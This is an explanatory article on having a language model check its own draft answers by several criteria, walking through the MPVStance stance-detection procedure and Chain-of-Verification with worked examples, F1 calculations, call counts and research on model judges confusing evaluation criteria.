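# Having a language model check its own answer for factual, logical and contextual errors

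## What it means for a model to check its answer by several criteria

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In ordinary use it gives a single-pass answer, which means it responds to one prompt and no separate check follows. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer and sometimes correct mistakes along the way, but the answer is still single-pass if nothing examines it afterwards. Checking by several criteria adds a stage that does this. The model writes a draft, then tests separately whether the facts are right, whether the reasoning holds, and whether the answer fits the text or situation it is about. Each of these is a criterion, and the model keeps or revises the draft depending on the results.

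The tests exist to catch hallucination, which is output that reads plausibly but is false, does not follow, or has no support in the text it is about. An invented example of each:

- False fact: a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Sydney".
- Invalid inference: a prompt states that every nurse at a clinic knows first aid and that Maria knows first aid, and the model concludes that Maria is a nurse there.
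- Misreading of context: a tenant writes "I'd renew the lease tomorrow if the heating worked", and the model's summary has the tenant agreeing to renew.

Catching each of these errors takes different evidence. Catching "Sydney" takes knowledge of the world. The error about Maria can be caught without looking anything up, because the conclusion does not follow from the premises, even if both premises are true and Maria is a nurse at the clinic. Only the email can settle what the tenant meant. A model that checked only facts would probably miss the errors about Maria and the tenant, which is the basic argument for using several criteria.

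Human fact-checkers already judge answers by several criteria. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but several chatbots stated rules that apply in one of the UK's four nations as if they applied in all of them. Someone who checked such an answer against that nation's official rules would find no error unless they also asked whom the answer was for.

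Not everyone uses "hallucination" this broadly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* uses "hallucination rate" on a set of factual questions to mean the share of wrong answers. *MPVStance* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method in which a model checks its own judgement of a text under eleven criteria. It also counts logical inconsistency as hallucination and, for its particular task, adds misread context and unsupported conclusions.

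### How often models still get things wrong

The figure depends heavily on what one counts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers one narrow kind of false fact, the names of software packages (ready-made code that a program installs by name) that do not exist. Each of five models produced about 40,000 responses, and between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named did not exist. All five rates were lower than the 5.2% average for commercial models in an earlier study, but higher than the 3.59% for that study's best model, GPT-4 Turbo, in 2024.

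Counting by response moves GPT-5.4-mini from the worst of the five to the best, with an invented package in 2.15% of its responses. This is mainly because it declined 31.51% of the prompts, and a refusal contains no invented packages.

Declining to answer matters just as much for factual questions. OpenAI reports results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short questions that each have one right answer. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by correct answers would put the older model slightly ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

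For a more recent model, Elite Content Marketer's *AI hallucination statistics* reproduces figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Sonnet 5. On factual questions without web search, the model answered 46.9% correctly and 26.5% incorrectly, and declined to answer 26.6%. About 36% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. The gap between this and the roughly 4% for packages probably comes more from the questions than from the models. Either way, enough errors remain for a checking stage to be worth considering.

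### Who checks, and in what steps

A person can check the answer, and often should when the stakes are high. But Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved. Users also tend to follow incorrect automated advice, partly because they overlook signs that something is wrong, according to a finding from the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 cited in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

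Where a tool exists, it is faster and usually more reliable. For example, a tool can check whether a software package exists by looking up its name in a public registry. No comparable tool exists for the tenant's email, and many of the tasks people give models are more like the email than the package lookup.

The remaining option is to use a language model as the checker. The checker is the model, or the single call to a model, that answers questions about the draft or judges it. It can be a different model from the one that wrote the draft, with different training, so it may make different mistakes. When the same model writes and checks the draft, the process is called self-verification. The check is usually a fresh call with a new prompt, so the model need not see its earlier reasoning. Self-verification is convenient because it requires no second system and works on any subject the model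 can discuss. The worry is that whatever in the model's training led to "Sydney" is still there during the check.

The categories overlap in practice. A self-verifying model can use retrieval, in which software fetches outside documents and gives them to the model as evidence, as MPVStance does. But the same model still determines what the documents imply for the draft.

The general loop has five steps:

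1. Draft: the model answers the user's question as it normally would.
2. Question: the model writes verification questions, each of which tests the draft under one criterion.
3. Answer: the checker answers those questions.
4. Compare: the checker sets the answers beside the draft and looks for disagreements.
5. Keep or revise: the model lets the draft stand, or rewrites it to fit what the checking turned up.

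In the tenant example, the draft says that the tenant will renew. A verification question about context might be "Does the tenant attach any condition to renewing?" According to the email, the heating has to work. The draft omits this condition, so the revised summary says that the tenant would renew if the landlord fixed the heating. These basic steps come from Chain-of-Verification, a method that Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023. MPVStance extended the questions to more criteria.

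None of this would make much sense if judging an answer were exactly as hard as producing one. The hope is that it is often easier, and equations are the case where this plainly holds. Consider

x⁵ − x = 240.

No general formula built from roots and ordinary arithmetic solves equations of the fifth degree, so finding x takes some searching or approximation. Checking a proposed answer takes one line. If the draft says x = 3, then 3⁵ is 243, and 243 − 3 = 240, as required. If the draft says x = 4, the left side comes to 1,020 and the draft is wrong. (Substitution shows that 3 is a solution. It does not show that there are no others, which would be a separate claim needing a separate check.)

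This works because the check is a different and shorter operation than the search, so a mistake in the search isn't especially likely to recur in the check. It also works because the two sides either match or don't, so the result is decisive.

Other claims share these advantages to varying degrees. A long draft may contain twenty claims, and a narrow question about one of them can be easier to answer than the broad request that produced all twenty. But if the user asked for the capital of Australia, the natural verification question is the same as the original, and a model without outside evidence has to rely on the same memory both times.

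### Stance detection

Stance detection means deciding whether a text is for, against or neutral towards a named target, such as a politician, a policy or a claim. Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection*, give the example of a tweet that calls climate change the world's biggest terror threat. The target is the claim that climate change is the real concern, and the correct label is "favor". Stance differs from sentiment, which is the general emotional tone of a text. The tweet's tone is grim, but its author agrees with the target.

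The MPVStance results come from two collections of texts that people had already labeled. *A Survey of Stance Detection on Social Media* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) describes both. SemEval-2016 has 4,870 tweets about six fixed targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalization of abortion. VAST has 23,525 texts from The New York Times on a wide range of topics. One source of difficulty is that a text may not mention its target, so the reader may have to work out that a remark about one thing implies a view about another.

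The typical hallucination in this task is a misreading of the text. In the MPVStance paper, Zhang and colleagues discuss a tweet which grants that scientists talk about climate change a lot and then says "we have more pressing issues", naming the economy and healthcare. The target is the claim that climate change is a real concern. They say the correct label is "against", because the tweet plays the issue down. A model may instead answer "favor" if it treats the concession about scientists as the tweet's main point. Fact-checking that concession would not reveal the mistake, because scientists do talk about climate change a lot.

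The label "favor" can't be checked by substitution, as a solution to the equation can. The checker has to reread the tweet and judge it better than it did the first time. The standard of correctness is also less definite, because it consists of labels that people chose. A careful reader could argue for "neutral" here, since the tweet ranks climate change below other problems without denying that it is a problem.

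### Precision, recall and F1

Results in stance detection mostly come as F1 scores, which combine two simpler measures. Suppose that a model labels 100 tweets, of which 40 are truly "against". It gives the label "against" to 50 tweets, and 30 of those deserve it. Precision is the share of the model's "against" labels that are right: 30 out of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the truly "against" tweets that the model found: 30 out of 40, or 0.75. F1 is

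2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which here comes to 0.90 / 1.35, or 0.67. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two. A model with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, where a plain average would give it 0.55.

Counting correct labels is not enough because some collections have far more of one label than another. If 90 of 100 tweets were "against", a model that always answered "against" would be right 90% of the time, but its recall and F1 for "favor" would both be zero.

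Each label has its own F1, and researchers then average them. The full (invented) results for the 100 tweets might look like this:

| Label | Tweets that truly have it | Tweets the model gave it to | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 40 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Favor | 30 | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Neutral | 30 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

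For VAST, Zhang and colleagues follow earlier work in averaging all three labels, which would give this model 0.65. For SemEval-2016 the convention is to average only "favor" and "against", which would give it 0.70. The model and its answers are identical in both cases, so a higher score on SemEval-2016 than on VAST does not by itself mean that a method did better there. (Neutral tweets still have some influence under the SemEval convention: each one that the model wrongly calls "against" lowers the precision for "against".)

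F1 also doesn't show why a label is wrong. It counts a misread concession and an invalid inference equally, and it counts a correct label as a full success even if the model reached it through bad reasoning. The MPVStance paper's evidence that checking reduces hallucination consists of F1 scores and accuracy (the share of correct labels), so its experiments directly measured only a reduction in wrong labels.

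## The procedure step by step, on one stance judgement

MPVStance runs the general loop by prompting an ordinary language model, and adds a final step that decides the label. Zhang and colleagues describe no extra training. They ran the procedure on three fairly small open models, versions of Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

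The example is the climate tweet, whose author has "more pressing issues to deal with right now" and whose correct label is "against". The tweet, the label and six of the questions below come from the paper. The other five questions, the draft, the answers, the comparisons and the revision are invented for illustration.

### The draft

The first step is

R = M(x, p)

where x is the text, p is the target, M is the model and R is the draft that the model writes. In the prompt, the model gets the tweet and the target, with instructions to choose "favor", "against" or "neutral" and to justify the choice. The justification matters because most of the later questions need something to test. A bare "neutral" contains no reasoning to fault.

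The paper is inconsistent about what the draft gets wrong in this example. Zhang and colleagues give the mistaken label as "favor" in their introduction but as "neutral" in their case study. Their sample questions fit "neutral" better, so suppose the model writes this:

> Neutral. The author notes that scientists often discuss climate change but would rather deal with the economy and healthcare. The tweet neither supports nor rejects the idea that climate change is a real concern.

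Only the label and the last sentence are wrong, though not obviously. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) reproduces the instructions for labeling tweets in SemEval-2016, where this target comes from. Annotators could infer that someone opposed the target from their support for something else. They could choose "neutral" only if the tweet gave some positive sign of neutrality, and there was a separate option for tweets with no clue either way. Fewer than 1% of tweets were labeled neutral under this rule, so the researchers merged the two categories. "Neutral" in this collection therefore almost always means that a reader can't tell the person's stance. Under those instructions, a stated preference for working on the economy and healthcare is a clue, and the draft doesn't account for it.

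### Eleven questions about the draft

The second step is

Qⱼ = fⱼ(R, x, p)

The subscript j runs from 1 to 11, one for each criterion. Qⱼ is the verification question for criterion j, and fⱼ is the prompt that produces it. Each prompt contains the draft, the tweet, the target, a description of what the question should test, and a sample question for the model to imitate. So the designers chose the criteria in advance, and the model words each question to fit the case.

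| Criterion | What the question should test | Question for this tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Does the draft match what the text states and implies? | Does "scientists talk about climate change a lot" capture the discussion correctly? |
| Logical reasoning | Does the draft's conclusion follow from the text? | Does "more pressing issues" imply less emphasis on climate change? |
| Contextual background | Does the draft take in the relevant background? | Does the draft reflect that the author puts the economy and healthcare first? |
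| Counterexample | Has the draft overlooked an opposing reading? | Could "more pressing issues" amount to dismissing the urgency of climate change? |
| Target relevance | Is the draft about the target, including indirect references to it? | Is the draft about climate change and not the other issues? |
| Neutrality | Is the draft neutral when it should be, and only then? | Is the draft wrongly neutral, given that the author plays climate change down? |
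| Expert perspective | Does the draft agree with established knowledge in the field? | Do researchers who study climate opinion count "we have bigger problems" as opposition? (invented) |
| Sentiment | Does the draft capture the emotional tone towards the target? | Is the author's tone towards climate change worried, indifferent or hostile? (invented) |
| Value and bias | Does the draft contain prejudices or value judgements? | Does the draft assume that a politely worded tweet can't express opposition? (invented) |
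| Stance strength | Does the draft make the stance too strong or too weak? | If the author opposes the target, how strongly? (invented) |
| Ambiguity resolution | Has the draft chosen the best of several possible readings? | Could "right now" mean that climate change is a real concern, but one for later? (invented) |

The prompt for the first criterion, factual accuracy, instructs the model to check whether the draft reflects the facts in the tweet, not whether the tweet itself is true.

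The neutrality row combines two different descriptions of the criterion. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues present it as a guard against calling a text neutral when it implies a clear stance. Their appendix prompt covers the opposite case, where the tweet calls for a neutral reading and the draft may be biased. If the model followed only the appendix prompt here, the question could reinforce the mistake.

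The sample question for neutrality already contains the judgement that the author plays down climate change, so a model that writes it has more or less found the error in the question-writing call, before any question is answered. The sample questions for logic, context and counterexample also overlap, since all three depend on what "more pressing issues" implies about climate change, so the eleven questions may not provide eleven separate pieces of evidence.

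### Answers from retrieved documents

The third step is

Aⱼ = g(Qⱼ, Dⱼ)

Each question j gets its own search, which returns the documents Dⱼ. The answering process is g, and the answer is Aⱼ.

The brackets do not include the draft, the tweet or the target. Taken literally, this means the model answers from the question and the documents alone. This should make it harder for the model to repeat the draft's mistake, although the question can still reveal the draft's answer, as the neutrality question does. *B-CARE* (Sabbaghan and Caragea, 2026) avoids this problem too, by using questions that do not depend on the label under test. Its checker receives only the text and the target, and scores the evidence for each possible label from 0 to 3.

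The MPVStance step probably wouldn't work exactly as the equation has it, because the question "Is the draft about climate change and not the other issues?" can't be answered without the draft. Either the question has to quote the relevant part of the draft, or the answering prompt has to include more than the equation shows. The appendix has no answering prompt, so the paper doesn't show which.

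The documents can help more with some questions than with others. A search for the expert question might find survey research on how people rank climate change against other issues. The logical question has to be answered from the wording of the tweet, which a document about climate change won't contain.

Retrieval can even mislead the checker. *When Annotators Agree but Labels Disagree*, by Bowen Zhang (2026), who is not one of the MPVStance authors, lists a tweet claiming that one volcano emits more pollution than humans have in their entire history. A search would show that the claim is false, but the tweet's label is "against" either way, because the label records the tweet author's attitude. A checker that confused the claim's truth with the author's attitude might fault a correct draft for repeating a falsehood.

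### Comparison and revision

The fourth step is

R′ = h(R, A)

A without a subscript is the full set of eleven answers, and R′ is the revised draft. The function h first has the model compare the draft with each answer separately, using a different prompt for each criterion, and then has it rewrite the draft to agree with the answers.

Each comparison prompt contains the draft, one answer and an instruction to describe any conflict between them. For factual accuracy, the model should look for claims in the draft that the answer contradicts, and for logical reasoning, places where the draft's argument conflicts with the answer. The counterexample, neutrality, stance strength and ambiguity prompts also include a request for suggestions to improve the draft.

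For four of the criteria, the invented answers and comparisons might look like this:

| Criterion | Answer | Comparison with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The author states that scientists discuss climate change a lot, but not whether they are right. | No conflict. |
| Logical reasoning | Calling other issues more pressing ranks climate change below them. | The draft mentions the preference but draws no conclusion from it. |
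| Neutrality | The author takes a side on how much attention climate change deserves. | This conflicts with the label and the last sentence. |
| Ambiguity resolution | "Right now" leaves room for concern later, but nothing else in the tweet expresses any. | The draft does not consider this reading. |

The revised draft could then be:

> The stance is against. The author acknowledges that scientists discuss climate change but treats it as less urgent than the economy and healthcare. "Right now" leaves some room for concern later, but the tweet as a whole plays down the issue.

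The equation for this step includes the answers but not the questions, so each answer has to make sense on its own, which a bare "yes" would not. The paper gives no rule for weighing answers that disagree, such as a vote or a minimum number of conflicts before the draft changes, so the weighing is left to the model as it rewrites.

The comparison prompts are biased towards finding errors. Most tell the model to identify, highlight or explain discrepancies, and none supplies a standard reply for a draft with no errors. The word "any" allows for finding no discrepancies, but a model trained to be helpful may invent one anyway, causing a false alarm in which the checker faults a correct answer.

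### The final label

The last step is

y′ = predict_final_stance(x, p, R′, V)

where V is the set of all eleven question-answer pairs and y′ is the final label. In the example, the model would receive the tweet, the target, the revised draft and the full record of the checking, and choose "against".

The revised draft already has a label, but one reason to keep this final step is that it gives the model the tweet again. The equations for answering and revising leave the tweet out, and only one of the eleven comparison prompts (the one for ambiguity) includes it, so during those steps the model works largely from whatever the draft, questions and answers quote. With the full tweet, the model can depart from the revised draft if the revision has drifted. It can also undo a good revision, because nothing in the equation requires the final label to match the one in R′.

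"Against" is a defensible label for this tweet, but still a judgement call. Bowen Zhang discusses a similar text, "Fix poverty first. Climate can wait." It is also labelled "against", but for giving climate change a low priority rather than for denying it. The study mainly concerns texts with signs of both stances, such as one whose writer accepts that climate change is real but opposes a carbon tax. The MPVStance tweet is a milder case of this if a reader takes its remark about scientists as acceptance of the science.

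Bowen Zhang had three graduate students label 60 texts about climate change as either "favor" or "against". Pairs of annotators agreed on 71% of the overall labels, but on an average of 87% when they judged separate aspects of the topic, such as government policy. People apparently read the texts in much the same way but differ on which aspect should decide the label. A checking procedure can correct a misreading, but it can't determine which aspect the original annotators cared about most unless someone specifies it.

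### The number of calls

If every question, answer and comparison gets its own call to the model, the total is 36:

| Step | What the call receives | Prompt in the appendix? | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | x, p | Yes | 1 |
| Question | R, x, p | Yes | 11 |
| Answer | Qⱼ, Dⱼ | No | 11 |
| Compare | R, Aⱼ | Yes | 11 |
| Revise | R, A | No | 1 |
| Final label | x, p, R′, V | No | 1 |

A single-pass answer takes one call. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many calls they used, but they list high computational demands and inefficiency in real-time use among the method's limitations. They also mention a prompt that guides retrieval. If the model writes each search query in a separate call, the total rises to 47.

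The equations have no early exit, so a correct draft goes through the same 36 calls as a wrong one. Labeling VAST's 3,006 test examples once would take 108,216 calls, compared with 3,006 for single-pass answers. The model would probably process more than 36 times as much text, because a tweet is short, while the answering prompts contain documents and the final prompt contains eleven questions with their answers.

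This is a lot of calls even compared with other multi-call stance detection methods. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Prompting and Multi-Agent Methods* (2026), methods in which several model "agents" debate a text need 7 to 12 times as many calls per text as methods based on prompting alone. If the prompting methods take one call each, MPVStance needs roughly three to five times as many calls as the debate methods.

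Checking m criteria takes 3m + 3 calls, so checking only facts, reasoning and context would take 12. Putting all the questions in one prompt, all the answers in another and all the comparisons in a third would reduce the total to six, whatever the number of criteria, but each answer could then influence the next.

The waiting time need not grow as fast as the number of calls. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) point out in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* that separate verification questions can run in parallel. MPVStance's questions and comparisons can too, so with enough hardware the 36 calls take six rounds. That is still too slow for some uses, but the wait is much less than 36 times that of a single call.

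### What carries over to ordinary questions

Chain-of-Verification had already applied most of these steps to general questions. In one of its examples, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others. The model then generates questions about where each of them was born and answers Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg. The final list keeps Trump and drops the other two.

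In the notation above, x becomes the user's request, and there is no separate target p. Dⱼ is empty because Dhuliawala and colleagues used no retrieval. There is no final labeling step because the revised text is the answer.

Dhuliawala and colleagues, however, write a question for each claim in the draft, such as one for each politician, while MPVStance writes one for each criterion, which works because its draft makes only one main claim. A long answer may need each claim checked under each criterion. Twenty claims and three criteria would give 60 questions. With one call for each question, answer and comparison, plus one each for the draft and the revision, that would take 182 calls. Anyone applying the method to long answers would probably have to select which claims to check.

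The comparison step also carries over, but it is less mechanical than it looks. Dhuliawala and colleagues illustrate it with a draft on the Mexican-American War that mentions the US annexation of Texas in 1845. The verification question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The two dates are consistent, because the United States annexed Texas nine years after it seceded, but the paper says the model should detect an inconsistency. The question was about a different event from the one in the draft, so a "correction" would have introduced an error into a true sentence. The same thing could happen with any of the eleven comparisons in MPVStance.

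As for the criteria, suppose that a tenant in Scotland asks whether a landlord may keep the deposit, and the model drafts an answer. Most of the eleven have an obvious use:

- Factual accuracy: does the rule in the draft exist? This now means checking the draft against the world, where MPVStance checks it against the tweet.
- Logical reasoning: does the conclusion follow from the rule and the facts that the tenant gave?
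- Contextual background: does the rule apply in Scotland?
- Counterexample: is there an exception that would reverse the answer?
- Target relevance: does the draft answer the question that the tenant asked?
- Expert perspective: would a housing lawyer agree?
- Value and bias: does the draft assume that one side is at fault?
- Ambiguity resolution: does "deposit" mean the security deposit or a fee paid to reserve the flat?

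Neutrality, sentiment and stance strength are mainly relevant to stance detection. Neutral is a possible label in that task, but an answer about the deposit shouldn't be neutral between a correct rule and an incorrect one. Stance strength is loosely similar to confidence, since a draft can sound more certain than it should given its evidence. A designer would have to write a new question to check for that, because the original prompt is about how intense someone's attitude is.

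Sentiment needs care even within stance detection. Mohammad and colleagues cite a tweet that calls Jeb Bush the only sane candidate in the Republican field, where the target is Donald Trump. The tweet never names Trump, but a reader can infer opposition to him from the praise for Bush. A sentiment question that captured only the praise would mislead the model, and a strict question about target relevance might lead it to conclude that the tweet is unrelated to Trump. The MPVStance prompts partly guard against these errors by telling the model to consider implicit sentiments and implicit references to the target.

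## Choosing the criteria and wording the questions

A criterion is worth including if it can fault a draft that the other criteria would pass. Suppose a user writes, "I'm visiting Canberra in July. What clothes should I pack?" These three drafts give the same bad advice for different reasons:

| Draft | Facts | Reasoning | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "July is summer in Canberra, so pack light clothes." | Wrong | Sound | Fits |
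| "July is winter in Canberra, so pack light clothes." | Right | Unsound | Fits |
| "July is summer in London, so pack light clothes." | Right | Sound | Wrong city |

How the model should revise a draft depends on why the draft failed. If the season is wrong, the model has to correct it and then change the advice, but if the inference is bad, it should leave the season alone. So a check should ideally identify the right reason for a failure, which model checkers often don't do.

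### Facts

A factual question tests a claim against the world or, in stance detection, against the text.

Factual questions can't catch a true claim that the draft misuses. They also often miss omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to question. "The tenant is keen to renew" is true but incomplete, and nothing in it would prompt a question about the heating.

A good factual question covers one claim and does not contain the draft's answer. "What is the capital of Australia?" meets both conditions but only repeats the original request. "In which city does the Australian Parliament meet?" is somewhat more likely to produce "Canberra", because it asks about the fact in a different way. The question also has to be about the same event as the claim, which Chain-of-Verification's question about Texas was not.

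### Reasoning

A logical question takes the premises as given and tests the step from them to the conclusion. It would therefore pass this argument: Sydney is the capital of Australia, and every national parliament meets in the capital, so Australia's parliament meets in Sydney. The conclusion follows, but both premises are false. (The Dutch parliament meets in The Hague, and the capital is Amsterdam.)

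For the error about Maria, "Does it follow that Maria is a nurse?" is a weak question because it invites a quick yes. A better one asks the checker to describe a situation in which every nurse at the clinic knows first aid and Maria knows first aid, but Maria is not a nurse. For example, she could be the receptionist. One such case proves that the conclusion doesn't follow. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it does, since the model may not have searched well.

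However, a check can be too strict. The advice in "July is winter in Canberra, so pack warm clothes" does not strictly follow either, because it assumes that Canberra, unlike Darwin, has cold winters. A checker that flagged every missing premise would raise false alarms about most useful answers. It is probably better to ask which unstated assumptions the draft relies on and whether any are doubtful.

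### Context

A contextual question compares the draft with the request or the source text. It can catch the advice about London, the lost condition in the tenant's email, and the chatbot answers that applied one UK nation's rules to all four. But it would miss a falsehood that suits the situation, such as an invented Scottish rule about deposits in an answer to a Scottish tenant. It also needs some context. If the traveler had not mentioned July, a checker could at most notice that the answer depends on the month.

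These questions are hard to word. "Does the tenant attach any condition to renewing?" suggests that there is a condition, and a model that thinks to ask it has probably half-noticed the heating already. "What does the tenant say about renewing?" avoids that suggestion, but the checker might answer "that they would do it tomorrow" and miss the heating again. A reasonable compromise is to ask the checker to quote every part of the email that bears on renewal.

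Model judges (models that grade text) may also be worse at this kind of criterion. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) concludes that they may be better suited to detecting clear, surface-level signs of unsafe text than to assessing aspects that depend on context. The paper covers safety ratings, so its finding may not fully apply to checking drafts.

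### Overlap between criteria

Four of MPVStance's eleven criteria (sentiment, stance strength, neutrality and ambiguity) test nearly the same thing. If the model misreads the climate tweet as neutral, it will probably also judge that a neutral label is appropriate, that the draft makes the stance about as strong as it should, that the tone is mild, and that no other reading is better, so the misreading would pass all four checks. A single question, "What attitude towards the target does the tweet express, and in which words?", would cover most of what these criteria test, including both of the paper's opposite versions of the neutrality check. Sentiment might still deserve its own question, since tone and stance can differ.

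Zhang and colleagues removed the multi-criteria checks only as a group, so their results can't show which of the eleven contribute and which are redundant.

A model can confuse criteria when applying them, even if their definitions are clearly distinct. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation, or producing text by computer). They planted errors in 1,000 texts, such as summaries, altering each text in 18 ways. Each alteration was meant to lower the scores for one criterion and any broader criterion that includes it, and leave the other scores unchanged.

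In one example, a summary reports Brian's advice that other tablet brands are better than Apple and that a Samsung is cheaper. The altered version has Brian recommending Apple and warning against Samsung "at all costs". It contradicts the source but is just as grammatical. The table has the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores for four of the alterations:

| Planted change | Grammaticality | Non-contradiction | Informativeness |
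|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting fact | 2.78 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| One statement negated | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The conflicting facts lowered the grammar score almost as much as the spelling mistakes did. Some errors hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores even under the right criterion. Negating a statement, for example by writing that Josh will *not* call Brian, lowered the non-contradiction score by only 0.61 points, and deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by 0.11. This suggests that GPT-3.5 may also miss errors like the tenant's missing condition, though the sentence deleted in the paper's example was a minor one. GPT-4 detected planted errors more reliably than GPT-3.5, but the errors also affected its unrelated scores more.

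Those models are old now, but the problem persists in newer ones. Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, measured it without planting errors. For each criterion, they split texts that people had already scored into two groups. In one group, the human score for that criterion is close to the text's scores for the other criteria. In the other, it is far from them, as with a fluent summary full of false claims. They then computed

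CorrGap = |r(close) − r(far)|

where r is the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores in each group. A judge that scores each criterion on its own merits should agree with people about equally well in both groups, giving a gap near zero. If other qualities influence the score, agreement should be worse in the "far" group. (Li and Chaturvedi split the texts separately at each level of the human score, so that the groups have similar score distributions.)

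GPT-5.4 mini had the best overall results of the ten models tested, but its gap on news summaries still averaged 0.20 and was statistically significant for all four criteria. Its gap averaged 0.15 across four kinds of text. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps.

### Keeping the criteria apart

Hu and colleagues got only slight and unstable improvements from telling the judge to ignore everything except the criterion in question. Li and Chaturvedi found that this instruction changed the average gap by 0.003 or less for each of three models. Their own method, DimCheck, edits the reasoning that a judge writes before giving a score. A model goes through the unrelated criteria one at a time and deletes remarks that belong to them, such as a complaint about narrative flow in a judgement of relevance. The judge then scores the text again from the edited reasoning. This reduced the average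 gap by about 0.02, with almost no change in accuracy, but most of the gap remained.

Narrower questions seem to work better. FactScore divides a summary into small claims and tests whether the source supports each one. Its gaps were 0.05 to 0.06 and not statistically significant, compared with 0.12 to 0.22 for general-purpose judges scoring the same criterion. This is probably because clumsy prose elsewhere in the summary has little influence on a checker that deals with one claim at a time. The result supports writing a separate factual question for each claim, as Chain-of-Verification does, even when the other criteria apply to the whole draft.

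Another option is to check each criterion in a separate call to the model, as MPVStance appears to do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied the equivalent problem in essay grading, called halo, in which a grader's general impression of an essay affects the scores for separate skills. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between skill scores after a statistical model accounts for the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity. When six cheaper models scored each of five skills in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved.

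Li and Chaturvedi's results are less clear on this point. Scoring all the criteria together widened the average gap considerably for Qwen3-32B (from 0.16 to 0.21), barely changed it for Llama 3.3 70B, and slightly narrowed it for Gemma 3 27B. On balance, separate calls seem worthwhile if the budget allows. They prevent one score from directly influencing the next, which is why *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate judgements in its main experiments. However, the model still reads the whole text in each call, so its general impression of the text may affect every score.

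Sunkavalli treats it as unresolved whether models have more halo than trained human graders. The first comparison suggested that they might, but when models and people scored the same essays on the same traits, there was no credible evidence of it.

Overlapping criteria can still be useful together. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) replaces a single judgement of a document's relevance to a search with separate grades for exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit. Models assign the grades, and the method combines them. In a 2024 challenge, the resulting ranking of search systems had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from human judgements. Topicality was essential but not sufficient on its own.

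However, the method was more generous than the human judges. This had little effect on the ranking because it raised every system's score by a similar amount. But a checker has to decide whether a single draft is good enough, and the same generosity would lead it to pass wrong answers (false acceptance).

Even well-separated criteria are of limited use if the model doesn't base its overall verdict on them. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements of this for models acting as judges. GPT-4o mini's own scores on the criteria explained 74% of the variation in its overall verdicts, but DeepSeek-R1-32B's explained only 10%.

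### Open, yes/no and leading questions

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared ways of wording verification questions on a list task with requests such as "Name some endemic orchids of Vietnam". The measure was precision, here the share of names in the final list that were correct:

| Questions | Answered separately from the draft | Written and answered in one prompt with the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template ("Does X answer the question?") | 0.16 | 0.13 |
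| Yes/no, written by the model | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Open, written by the model | 0.22 | 0.15 |

For the orchids, a yes/no question might be "Is this orchid found only in Vietnam?" and an open one "Where does this orchid grow?" Open questions did best, but only when the model answered them separately from the draft. This would make sense if open questions help by not revealing the draft's answer, because a prompt that includes the draft reveals it anyway. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples of ChatGPT's tendency to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether or not it is true.

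The differences are small, though. The task had 55 requests, and the version that answered open questions separately produced final lists averaging about two names each, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.22 is only three or four names. The experiment also covered only factual errors, so whether open wording helps as much with logical or contextual errors is unknown.

MPVStance, by contrast, mostly uses yes/no questions. All six questions that Zhang and colleagues give for the climate tweet are yes/no, and ten of the eleven sample questions in their prompts begin with a yes/no question. The exception, for value and bias, is about what biases are present in the draft, which implies that there are some. The sentiment sample continues with "What adjustments are needed?", which implies a mistake.

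If a model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests, the wording determines which way it errs. "Does the draft accurately reflect the tweet?" pushes it towards false acceptance, and "What adjustments are needed?" pushes it towards a false alarm. More neutral versions aren't hard to write:

| MPVStance question, paraphrased | Problem | More neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Does "more pressing issues" imply less emphasis on climate change? | It suggests the answer. | How does the author rank climate change against the other issues? |
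| Is the draft wrongly neutral, given that the author plays climate change down? | It contains the verdict. | What is the author's attitude towards the target? |
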